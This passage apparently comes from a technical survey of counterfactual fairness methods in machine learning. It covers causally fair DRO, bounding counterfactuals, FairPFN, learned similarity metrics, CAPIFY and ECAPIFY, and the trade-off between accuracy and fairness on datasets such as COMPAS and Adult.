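The graph may be uncertain too. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério et al. (2026) audit a trained classifier under many plausible graphs and measure how much each person's counterfactual score varies among them. They also describe earlier work by Russell and colleagues, who train a predictor to be approximately fair under several hand-built causal models at once. A DRO version could let the adversary move each person to their twin under any candidate model at zero transport cost. This would protect people whichever candidate is right, but it can remove a lot of information.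 In the example with $U$ and $1 - U$, a person with 0.9 in group 0 would have twins with 0.9 and 0.1 in group 1, and the model would have to treat all three alike.

### Bounding the counterfactuals

Another response is to report a range for the counterfactual quantity instead of a single estimate, which researchers call partial identification. Rho and colleagues do this for measures of counterfactual fairness, without assuming additive noise or ruling out hidden common causes. Their method has three steps:

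1. A causal discovery algorithm finds the graphs that are compatible with the data, and the analyst removes any that conflict with domain knowledge.
2. For each remaining graph, a sampler draws many complete causal models that could have generated the data and calculates the fairness measure in each.
3. The analyst pools the results and reports the interval that contains 95% of them.

All recorded variables must be categorical. Rho and colleagues prove that the hidden variables then need only a limited number of states to reproduce the data and the fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the 95% intervals consistently contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

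On the COMPAS data, only some intervals determine the direction of an effect. Rho and colleagues asked how a woman's chance of a risk score above 5 out of 10 would change if she were a man. For women charged with a misdemeanor who had at most two prior offenses, the chance would rise by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and at most two prior offenses, the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 31. For women with a felony charge and more than two prior offenses, the chance would fall by between 2 and 41 points.

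The interval for race is much narrower, mainly because Rho and colleagues' graph has no causal path from race to the score. Under this graph, the counterfactual effect of race is exactly zero and the whole observed gap of 25 points counts as spurious, so their interval for the spurious effect, from 23 to 28 points, mostly reflects sampling error. Someone who believes that race affects criminal charges or prior records would reject both the graph and the interval.

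The 95% intervals also depend on which causal models the sampler tends to draw. When several models fit the data equally well, more data can't remove this dependence, and a model whose value falls outside the interval may fit as well as one whose value falls inside it. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst-case range.

### Neural causal models and pretrained models

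Neural networks can replace the regression equations, but they don't remove the need for assumptions. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) starts from a known graph and uses neural networks for its equations. Another network performs abduction by generating noise terms that fit a person's recorded features. Training also requires that the individual counterfactuals for moving everyone to group 1 together have the distribution that the causal model predicts for that intervention.

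Both $U$ and $1 - U$ satisfy this requirement, since $Y(1)$ is uniform either way. For such cases, Kher and colleagues offer an optional penalty that favors counterfactuals close to the person's recorded features. Here it would pair 0.9 with 0.9. That is a reasonable default, but it would be wrong if changing groups reversed people's positions.

They tested the method on a synthetic insurance dataset and on real crime data with 1,794 training records. Their fairness penalty gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than an earlier method's penalty. But they used counterfactuals from their own generator for both penalties, so the comparison doesn't test whether those counterfactuals are more accurate.

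FairPFN, the model by Robertson and colleagues, does not require a causal graph from the user. They pretrained it on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models, in each of which a binary protected attribute influences other variables and has no causes. For each synthetic dataset, they also generated the outcomes that would have arisen without the attribute's influence, and trained FairPFN to predict these from the biased data. Given a new dataset, FairPFN in effect averages over the causal models that could explain the data. Where several models fit equally well, its predictions depend on how common each kind was in pretraining.

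Robertson and colleagues compared FairPFN with other methods, some of which had access to the true causal quantities, on 600 synthetic datasets. On 40% of the datasets, no competitor beat it on both fairness and accuracy. On real data about law school students and on Adult, changing the protected attribute altered its predicted probabilities by less than 0.01 on average. For individuals, the change stayed below 0.05 in the law school data but reached 0.2 on Adult. The real-data tests relied on assumed causal graphs to generate the counterfactuals.

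FairPFN handles only one binary protected attribute. If that attribute has causes, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier. In the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more strongly correlated with sex.

FairPFN also can't directly supply a transport cost, because it returns predictions instead of twins or distances. It is trained to predict outcomes with the attribute's influence removed, while causally fair DRO keeps every person's recorded label. Kher and colleagues' generator is easier to combine with DRO, since its counterfactuals could serve as the twins in the twin loss.

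### Learning the metric from judgments of similarity

An analyst can also skip the structural equations and ask people who is similar to whom. In the example with models A and B, a reliable judgment that $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, N)$ are twins would show that model B is right, which observations and experiments cannot do.

In their paper on causal fair metrics, Ehyaei and colleagues train a neural network to turn each person's features into a short list of numbers, and take the distance between two lists as the distance between two people. They consider three kinds of training information:

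- Distances give a number for each pair. Training penalizes the difference between the number and the network's distance.
- Similar-or-not labels say whether a pair is within the radius. Training pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until they are at least a set margin from each other.
- Triplets say which of two people is closer to a third. Training penalizes the network when it puts them in the wrong order.

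The experiments used 10,000 generated examples for each causal model and were repeated with 100 random seeds. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned metric correctly places inside or outside the radius. The results for Adult also include the root-mean-square error of the learned distances.

| Training information | Accuracy, radius 0.10 | Distance error, radius 0.10 | Accuracy, radius 0.20 | Distance error, radius 0.20 |
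|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.955 | 0.078 |
| Similar-or-not labels | 0.822 | 0.134 | 0.825 | 0.266 |
| Triplets | 0.619 | 0.228 | 0.805 | 0.457 |

With labels or triplets, the typical error is larger than the radius. Labels show only which side of the radius a pair is on, so training on them does little to make the network's exact distances accurate. In a comparison averaged over several experiments, the network missed almost no similar pairs but wrongly counted 15.5% of all pairs as similar. An adversary using this metric can therefore reach people who are not similar, which makes training stricter than intended but seldom leaves a similar person unprotected.

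Triplets contain even less information. Doubling every distance would leave their order unchanged, so triplets can't show which pairs are within 0.10 of each other. Ehyaei and colleagues also set the triplet margin to zero, so a network could get a perfect training score by placing everyone at the same point. Adding a penalty for correlation among the network's outputs raised average accuracy with triplets from 0.669 to 0.763, but made almost no difference with distances or labels.

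Knowing the number of unprotected noise terms and the right way to combine their differences also raised average accuracy, from 0.882 to 0.983 with distances, from 0.812 to 0.845 with labels and from 0.708 to 0.763 with triplets. Deeper networks did not help. In Ehyaei and colleagues' results, accuracy with triplets fell from 0.642 with five layers to 0.543 with fourteen, although they write that triplets work better with deeper networks.

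Ehyaei and colleagues calculated the training information from a causal model they assumed for each dataset, without using human judgments. Their model for Adult contained only sex, age and education. The experiments therefore show how well a network can recover a known formula from thousands of consistent examples. Human judges would disagree with one another, and they would still face the original problem of estimating causal effects, because deciding whether a particular man and woman are twins requires an opinion about how much sex affects education. A judge who only compared the recorded features would teach the network an ordinary distance.

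#### ECAPIFY

ECAPIFY adapts CAPIFY, the penalty method from the section on training, to a learned metric. It uses the metric to estimate each person's twins, and adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\max_a\left\{\mu_1\,\ell(\ddot v_a) + \mu_2\left|\Delta^\top\nabla_v\,\ell(\ddot v_a)\right| + \mu_3\,\hat\gamma(\ddot v_a)\right\}.$$

For a small change $\Delta$ in the features, the three parts are the loss at a twin, the change in loss predicted from its slope there, and the error in that prediction. ECAPIFY measures the slope at the twins and scales it by the size of the change, which avoids two of CAPIFY's weaknesses. But it changes the features directly instead of the noise terms. If education raises income, ECAPIFY tests a change in education without the extra income that would follow.

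Ehyaei and colleagues compared the methods on real and synthetic data by their unfair area, the share of people for whom some point within the radius receives a different decision. At a radius of 0.01, ECAPIFY's unfair area was about as small as CAPIFY's, which was given the structural equations. It was clearly smaller than with ordinary or standard adversarial training, and accuracy remained high. That radius is well below the typical distance errors in the table, so the result probably depends more on finding the twins than on measuring small distances around them. The assumed causal model supplied both the training information and the fairness test, so the experiment couldn't reveal unfairness caused by a mistake in that model.

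## Measuring the effect on fairness and accuracy

Causally fair DRO usually costs some accuracy on the recorded data, in exchange for treating twins and near neighbors alike. Ehyaei and colleagues measure this exchange with four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of people whose label the classifier predicts correctly.
- Twin disagreement is the share of people who get a different decision from at least one of their twins.
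- The non-robust share is the share of people whose decision would change if their noise terms shifted by a causal distance of at most $\delta$, with the protected attribute fixed.
- The unfair area is the share of people for whom some point within causal distance $\delta$, in any group, receives a different decision.

At radius zero, the unfair area equals twin disagreement. At a positive radius, it is at least as large as the larger of twin disagreement and the non-robust share.

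In the three-variable test model from the section on building the metric, the log-odds of a positive label are $X_1 + X_2$, which equals $A + U_2$. The most accurate rule approves everyone for whom $A + U_2$ is above 0, so the cutoff for $U_2$ is 0 in group 0 and −1 in group 1. Twins get different decisions if their $U_2$ lies between −1 and 0, which is true for 34% of people. The unfair area at radius 0.05 extends this band by 0.05 at each end and covers 37% of people. Only about 3% of people are within 0.05 of their own group's cutoff.

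A radius is hard to interpret without units. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that age in the Adult data has a standard deviation of 13.6 years. When age is standardized, a radius of 0.05 therefore allows a change of about eight months, and a radius of 0.01 about seven weeks.

### Results for causally fair DRO

Ehyaei and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult, COMPAS and data from the test model. They compared causally fair DRO with ordinary training, pointwise adversarial training under an ordinary norm, and a method from *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020). The table gives the unfair area and the non-robust share at a radius of 0.05.

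| Data | Training | Accuracy | Twin disagreement | Unfair area | Non-robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Adult | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Adult | Recourse | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Adult | Causally fair DRO | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
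| COMPAS | Recourse | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | Causally fair DRO | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Test model | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Test model | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Test model | Recourse | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Test model | Causally fair DRO | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On COMPAS and the test model, causally fair DRO removes nearly all twin disagreement and lowers accuracy by two or three points. On Adult, it lowers accuracy by six points and improves fairness only slightly, since 98% of people already got the same decision as their twins under ordinary training.

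The protected attribute in both real datasets was sex. Race was an ordinary feature in the COMPAS model, so a difference in race counts as a real difference between defendants under the metric. The 5% unfair area on COMPAS therefore does not measure racial discrimination, the subject the dataset is best known for.

Nearly all of the improvement on real data is in twin disagreement, which falls from 22% to 1% on COMPAS. The non-robust share stays at 4% on COMPAS and rises slightly on Adult. Ehyaei and colleagues attribute the rise to a poor fit of their linear equations. A positive training radius is supposed to lower the non-robust share, so neither real dataset shows any benefit from using one.

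The benefit in the test model seems large, a drop from 15% to 2%, but the 15% is doubtful. The reported non-robust share under ordinary training is 13% even at a radius of 0.01. With a linear rule and normally distributed noise terms, no more than about 2% of people can be that close to the boundary, even after standardization. The reported share may be higher because the published formula also allows shifts in the protected attribute, which have zero transport cost.

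### What the comparison leaves out

On Adult, a model that predicts a low income for everyone might have done better than causally fair DRO on both accuracy and unfair area. Only about a quarter of the people in that dataset earn over $50,000, so this model would be right about 75% of the time and have no unfair area. Causally fair DRO reached 73% accuracy with an unfair area of 4%. This comparison is approximate because the preparation of the data may have changed the class balance. The trained model did predict both high and low incomes, because otherwise its unfair area would have been zero.

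None of the baselines isolates the effect of the transport cost, which would require comparing causally fair DRO with Wasserstein DRO under a Euclidean cost. The adversarial baseline is the closest, but it uses a pointwise adversary, so it differs from causally fair DRO in two respects. SenSR, the best-known earlier method with a zero cost for sensitive changes, is also missing. The recourse method, which isn't meant to make models fair, rewards models that have an approved point close to each person, and this can increase the unfair area.

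Training on the twin loss alone would show how much the positive radius contributes. The COMPAS figures suggest that the answer is very little.

Ehyaei and colleagues' own work on causal adversarial perturbations includes a still simpler baseline. After ordinary training, the lender approves anyone who has an approved twin, which removes all twin disagreement without retraining. In the test model, this changes the most accurate rule into one that approves everyone with $U_2$ above −1 and lowers accuracy from 70.5% to 66.7%. Causally fair DRO had 66% accuracy and 3% twin disagreement in the same model.

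As in the ECAPIFY experiments, the fairness measures on Adult and COMPAS use the same assumed causal model as training, so they can't detect errors in that model. The test model doesn't have this problem because its true equations are known.

### CAPIFY's results

Ehyaei and colleagues evaluated CAPIFY, the penalty method described in the section on training, on six datasets. They used neural networks with three hidden layers for four of them and logistic regression for the other two, the test model and the independent-features data. They again measured the unfair area at a radius of 0.05.

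| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CAPIFY | Unfair area, ordinary | Unfair area, CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Independent features | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Test model | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Simulated loans | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Nonlinear test model | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The best result is on Adult, where accuracy fell by two points and the unfair area shrank by two-thirds. CAPIFY's Matthews coefficient there is 0.49, against 0.53 for ordinary training. This coefficient is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, so CAPIFY's accuracy on Adult isn't due only to the class balance. Ehyaei and colleagues did not report the coefficient for causally fair DRO.

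The independent-features data serve as a control because the sensitive attribute affects no other variable. On these data, CAPIFY reduces disagreement between counterfactual twins from 2% to zero without losing accuracy. On the simulated loans, where gender affects education, loan size, loan duration and income, CAPIFY lowers accuracy by 15 points, and 22% of people still get a different decision from their twin.

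The results on the nonlinear model are hard to interpret. Its published label formula gives everyone at least a 50% chance of a positive label, so the most accurate rule is to predict a positive label for everyone. That rule would be about 79% accurate and have no unfair area. Ordinary training reached only 71% accuracy, so the labels probably came from a different formula.

The two sets of experiments also gave inconsistent results. Ordinary training on Adult produced 18% twin disagreement with a neural network and 2% with logistic regression, so the choice of classifier mattered more than most of the fairness methods. Both papers used logistic regression for the test model, but adversarial training produced 19% twin disagreement in the DRO paper and 90% in the CAPIFY paper.

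Training directly against the causal pointwise adversary also gave 90% on the test model, with 59% accuracy. Predicting a positive label for everyone would have been 59.8% accurate, with no disagreement and a lower worst-case loss than a model with those results could have. The optimizer evidently failed to minimize the worst-case loss, so a poor result for one of these methods may reflect its implementation.

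Ehyaei and colleagues suggest judging the trade-off by combining accuracy with the unfair area. If the unfair area is subtracted from accuracy with equal weight, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone in the Adult dataset scores about 0.75, higher than CAPIFY (0.71) and causally fair DRO (0.69).

### Why accuracy falls

The test model allows us to calculate how much accuracy each part of the method costs.

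Twins have the same noise terms, so a model that treats them alike can use only $U_2$, not $A$, to predict the label. The most accurate such model approves everyone with $U_2$ above −0.5, the point where the average chance of a positive label across the two groups is one half. Its accuracy is 68.4%, compared with 70.5% for the best rule that uses $A$. No training method can avoid this loss of 2.1 points if twins must receive the same decision.

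Leaving $A$ out of the model's inputs makes the loss larger. The best linear rule that still treats twins alike then uses the score $X_1 + 2X_2$ from the section on training and is about 66.7% accurate.

The adversary switches a person's group but keeps the recorded label, even though group affects the label in the test model. The table compares this adversary with one that draws a new label from the equation for the new group. The radius is zero in both cases.

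| Rule | Actual error rate | Worst case, label kept | Worst case, label redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if $A + U_2 > 0$ | 29.5% | 50.6% | 37.2% |
| Approve if $U_2 > -0.5$ | 31.6% | 31.6% | 41.5% |

Training favors the rule that treats twins alike when labels are kept, because switching groups can't increase that rule's errors, but it favors the rule that uses the attribute when labels are redrawn. Keeping the labels therefore makes the method enforce equal treatment, and it reflects a moral judgment that the attribute's effect on the outcome should not count.

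Leaving the label unchanged does not necessarily reduce accuracy further. If the model can treat twins exactly alike, its twin loss equals its ordinary loss, and accuracy falls only because of the lost information. If the model's form prevents this, accuracy can fall further, because training then penalizes correct predictions about people in the other group as errors.

With a positive radius, the robustness penalty shrinks the weight on $U_2$. The penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, so the cutoff moves away from −0.5 until the model approves everyone. With $p = 1$ and unlimited data, accuracy is still about 68.1% at a radius of 0.05, but it falls to 66.5% at 0.10.

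The reported 66% accuracy for causally fair DRO is about 2.4 points below that of the best rule that treats twins alike. The penalty could explain most of this gap if the training radius was near 0.10. But ordinary training was also about 1.5 points below its own optimum, which suggests incomplete optimization or limited data contributed to both shortfalls.

An error in the causal model can reduce accuracy without achieving the fairness meant to justify the loss. Suppose the analyst estimates the direct effect of $A$ on $X_2$ as 2 when it is really 1. The term the model treats as noise is then $U_2 - A$, which overcorrects by one unit. The best rule based on this term is right 63% of the time, five points below the best truly invariant rule, and about 24% of people still get a different decision from their twin under the true model.

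### The minimum price of counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) derive the smallest possible loss for models that predict a number. Their example is a student whose gender and ability both influence coursework, which influences a future grade. They assume that ability is independent of gender and can be recovered from the observed data. Disturbances such as a distracting neighbor also affect coursework. Their counterfactual draws new values for these disturbances, whereas a twin would keep the original values.

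The best fair prediction takes two steps:

1. Find the student's rank, by predicted grade, among students of the same gender and ability.
2. Average the predicted grades at that rank across the genders, weighted by each gender's share of the population.

If all the noise terms are recoverable, the rule has nothing left to rank and averages the twins' predictions. In the test model, a person with $U_2 = 0$ has a 50% chance of a positive label in group 0 and a 73% chance in group 1. With groups of equal size, the fair prediction for both twins is 62%. Applying a cutoff of 50% to these averages gives the best invariant rule from the previous subsection. A lender that knows the equations can therefore approximate this rule without an adversary by averaging an ordinary model's predictions over each person's twins.

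Generali Lince and colleagues also show how the price changes when some unfairness remains. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate predictor and $f_0^*$ the best fair one. If the unfairness may be at most a fraction $\alpha$ of that of $f^*$, the best predictor is

$$f_\alpha^* = \sqrt{\alpha}\, f^* + (1-\sqrt{\alpha})\, f_0^*,$$

and its excess squared error is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times that of $f_0^*$. Unfairness here is the average squared distance between the groups' predictions and a common distribution, at each level of ability. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the predictor removes three-quarters of the unfairness for a quarter of the full price. Removing 99% costs 81% of the full price, so the last few percent are by far the most expensive.

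These formulas are for squared error and don't transfer directly to yes-or-no decisions. A small change in scores may change many decisions if many people are near the cutoff, or it may change none.

Learning the best fair predictor also takes a lot of data. The procedure's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data, and provably no method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data.

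They tested the procedure on records of over 21,000 US law students, predicting first-year grades for Black and White students. It removed 99.1% of the measured unfairness and increased the root-mean-square error by 5.4%. Predicting from estimated latent ability alone, as Kusner and colleagues proposed, removed 99.85% but increased the error by 8.6%. When a neural network estimated ability instead of a structural model, the procedure removed only 80% of the unfairness and increased the error by 0.2%. The reduction in unfairness and the increase in error thus both depend on what the analyst counts as ability.

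### When another rule has better results in both groups

Nilforoshan and colleagues question whether causal fairness constraints are worth imposing. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, they prove that rules satisfying common causal definitions of fairness are almost always dominated, meaning there is another rule that everyone who values both qualified candidates and diversity would prefer.

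An invented lending case shows how this can happen. Half the applicants in each of two equal groups have a certain trait, which group membership does not affect. The trait raises the chance of repayment in group 0 and lowers it in group 1:

| | With the trait | Without the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 60% |
| Group 1 | 40% | 60% |

The lender can fund half of all applicants. To be counterfactually fair, it must treat people with the trait alike in both groups, so its average repayment rate is 60% whichever half it funds. If it instead funds people with the trait in group 0 and people without it in group 1, the rate rises to 70%, and each group receives as many loans as before. A lender, a regulator and a campaigner for equal representation could all prefer this rule.

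A rejected applicant in group 1 who has the trait could still object, because they would have received the loan in group 0. The argument is based on successful loans and group totals and gives no weight to this complaint, which counterfactual fairness was designed to address. The two sides therefore disagree more about what is important than about what the rules do.

Domination also requires that how candidates rank by their chance of success within a group depend on which group it is. In the test model, a higher $U_2$ improves that chance in both groups. Applying the same cutoff to everyone therefore selects the strongest candidates in each group, and no other rule that approves the same number from each group could do better. The theorem is about typical causal models, and simple additive models like this one are exceptions.

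### Accuracy against biased labels

Accuracy compares decisions with recorded labels, which may be unfair. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue that researchers should measure performance in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome.

Researchers simulated loan applications in both the real and the desired world. They trained classifiers on the real-world data, with increasing penalties for a gap between the groups' average predictions, and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. As the penalty increased, the AUC fell on real-world test data but rose on data from the desired world.

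Leininger and colleagues found the same pattern in 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, although the changes were small. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants but 48.6% of Black applicants. The desired world cannot be observed here, so they estimated it with two methods that adjust each applicant's features and outcome to remove the effect of race.

A similar reversal occurs in the test model. On the recorded labels, the rule that uses $A$ was right 70.5% of the time and the best invariant rule 68.4%. If group 0's label equation applied to everyone, the same two rules would be right 63.7% and 65.2% of the time.

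Leininger and colleagues construct the desired world by removing the attribute's effect, so models that ignore this effect naturally do better there. The reversal therefore follows from the moral judgment and can't support it or show that the labels are biased.

Whether corrected labels are the right standard depends on what the label records. The Wisconsin labels are lenders' decisions, so a model that reproduces them accurately may also reproduce the lenders' prejudice. If the label instead records repayment, and past discrimination has left some applicants poorer and less able to repay, the lender still loses money when they default. Measuring accuracy only on corrected labels would hide that loss, so a lender should report accuracy on both the original and corrected labels.

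### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Researchers have disputed whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to it, and the answer depends on the causal model.

If the noise terms are independent of the protected attribute, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, because the prediction depends only on noise terms that have the same distribution in each group. In the test model, the best invariant rule approves 69% of each group.

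The implication fails when something else links the attribute to the other features, as birthplace does in the COMPAS example from the section on choosing effects.

Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness either. In the section on building the metric, one lender approved applicants with positive noise terms in one group and those with negative noise terms in the other. That lender satisfied parity but gave every pair of twins opposite decisions.

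Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness sometimes select the same rule. If one noise term determines everyone's rank within their group, and the lender approves the top 40% of each group, twins have the same rank and get the same decision. Demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness here only because changing a person's group does not change their rank.

Generali Lince and colleagues find, more generally, that counterfactual fairness in their setting is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of the latent ability. Parity across the whole population is a weaker condition, because differences at one level can cancel differences at another.

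In a simulation, greater ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares high values of the feature in one group with low values in the other, while overall parity matches high values with high values. A method that enforced overall parity removed the gap between the groups' distributions but left a quarter of the counterfactual unfairness.

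Demographic parity is practical for auditors because it requires no causal model. If the attribute has no causes and shares none with the other features, a clear gap in approval rates is evidence that some twins get different decisions. But equal approval rates do not show that twins are treated alike.

### Reporting the trade-off as a curve

A single accuracy figure and a single unfair area, like those in the published results, conceal how much depends on the radius. A lender or researcher could report the whole trade-off as follows:

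1. Before training, choose which effects to discount, the structural equations, the norm and the exponent $p$. State the radius in familiar units, such as months of age or dollars of income.
2. Train an ordinary model, then one at radius zero, then others at increasing radii until the model gives everyone the same decision. Leininger and colleagues use a similar design for their fairness penalty: they find the strength that reduces the group gap to about one percentage point, then train 11 models from no penalty up to that strength.
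3. Add a constant prediction, an ordinary model with predictions averaged over twins, SenSR, and Wasserstein DRO with a Euclidean cost. Give the last two their own range of radii, because equal radii under different metrics are not equally strict.
4. Measure accuracy, balanced accuracy, twin disagreement and the non-robust share on held-out data. Measure the unfair area at one fixed radius for all models.
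5. Repeat the fairness measurements under other plausible causal models that training did not use, and report approval rates by group.
6. Repeat the training with different seeds and samples, and report the spread as well as the average.

We can approximate the curve for the test model, assuming unlimited data, $p = 1$ and an unpenalized intercept. The last column uses a fixed radius of 0.05.

| Training | Accuracy | Twin disagreement | Unfair area |
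|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% | 34% | 37% |
| DRO, $\delta = 0$ | 68.4% | 0% | 3.5% |
| DRO, $\delta = 0.05$ | 68.1% | 0% | 3.2% |
| DRO, $\delta = 0.10$ | 66.5% | 0% | 2.3% |
| DRO, $\delta = 0.15$ | 60.7% | 0% | 0.3% |
| DRO, $\delta = 0.20$ | 59.8% | 0% | 0% |

Switching from ordinary training to training with radius zero lowers accuracy by 2.1 points and eliminates twin disagreement. Raising the radius from zero to 0.15 lowers accuracy by nearly eight more points and reduces the unfair area by only about three, mostly because the cutoff moves to a range with few people.
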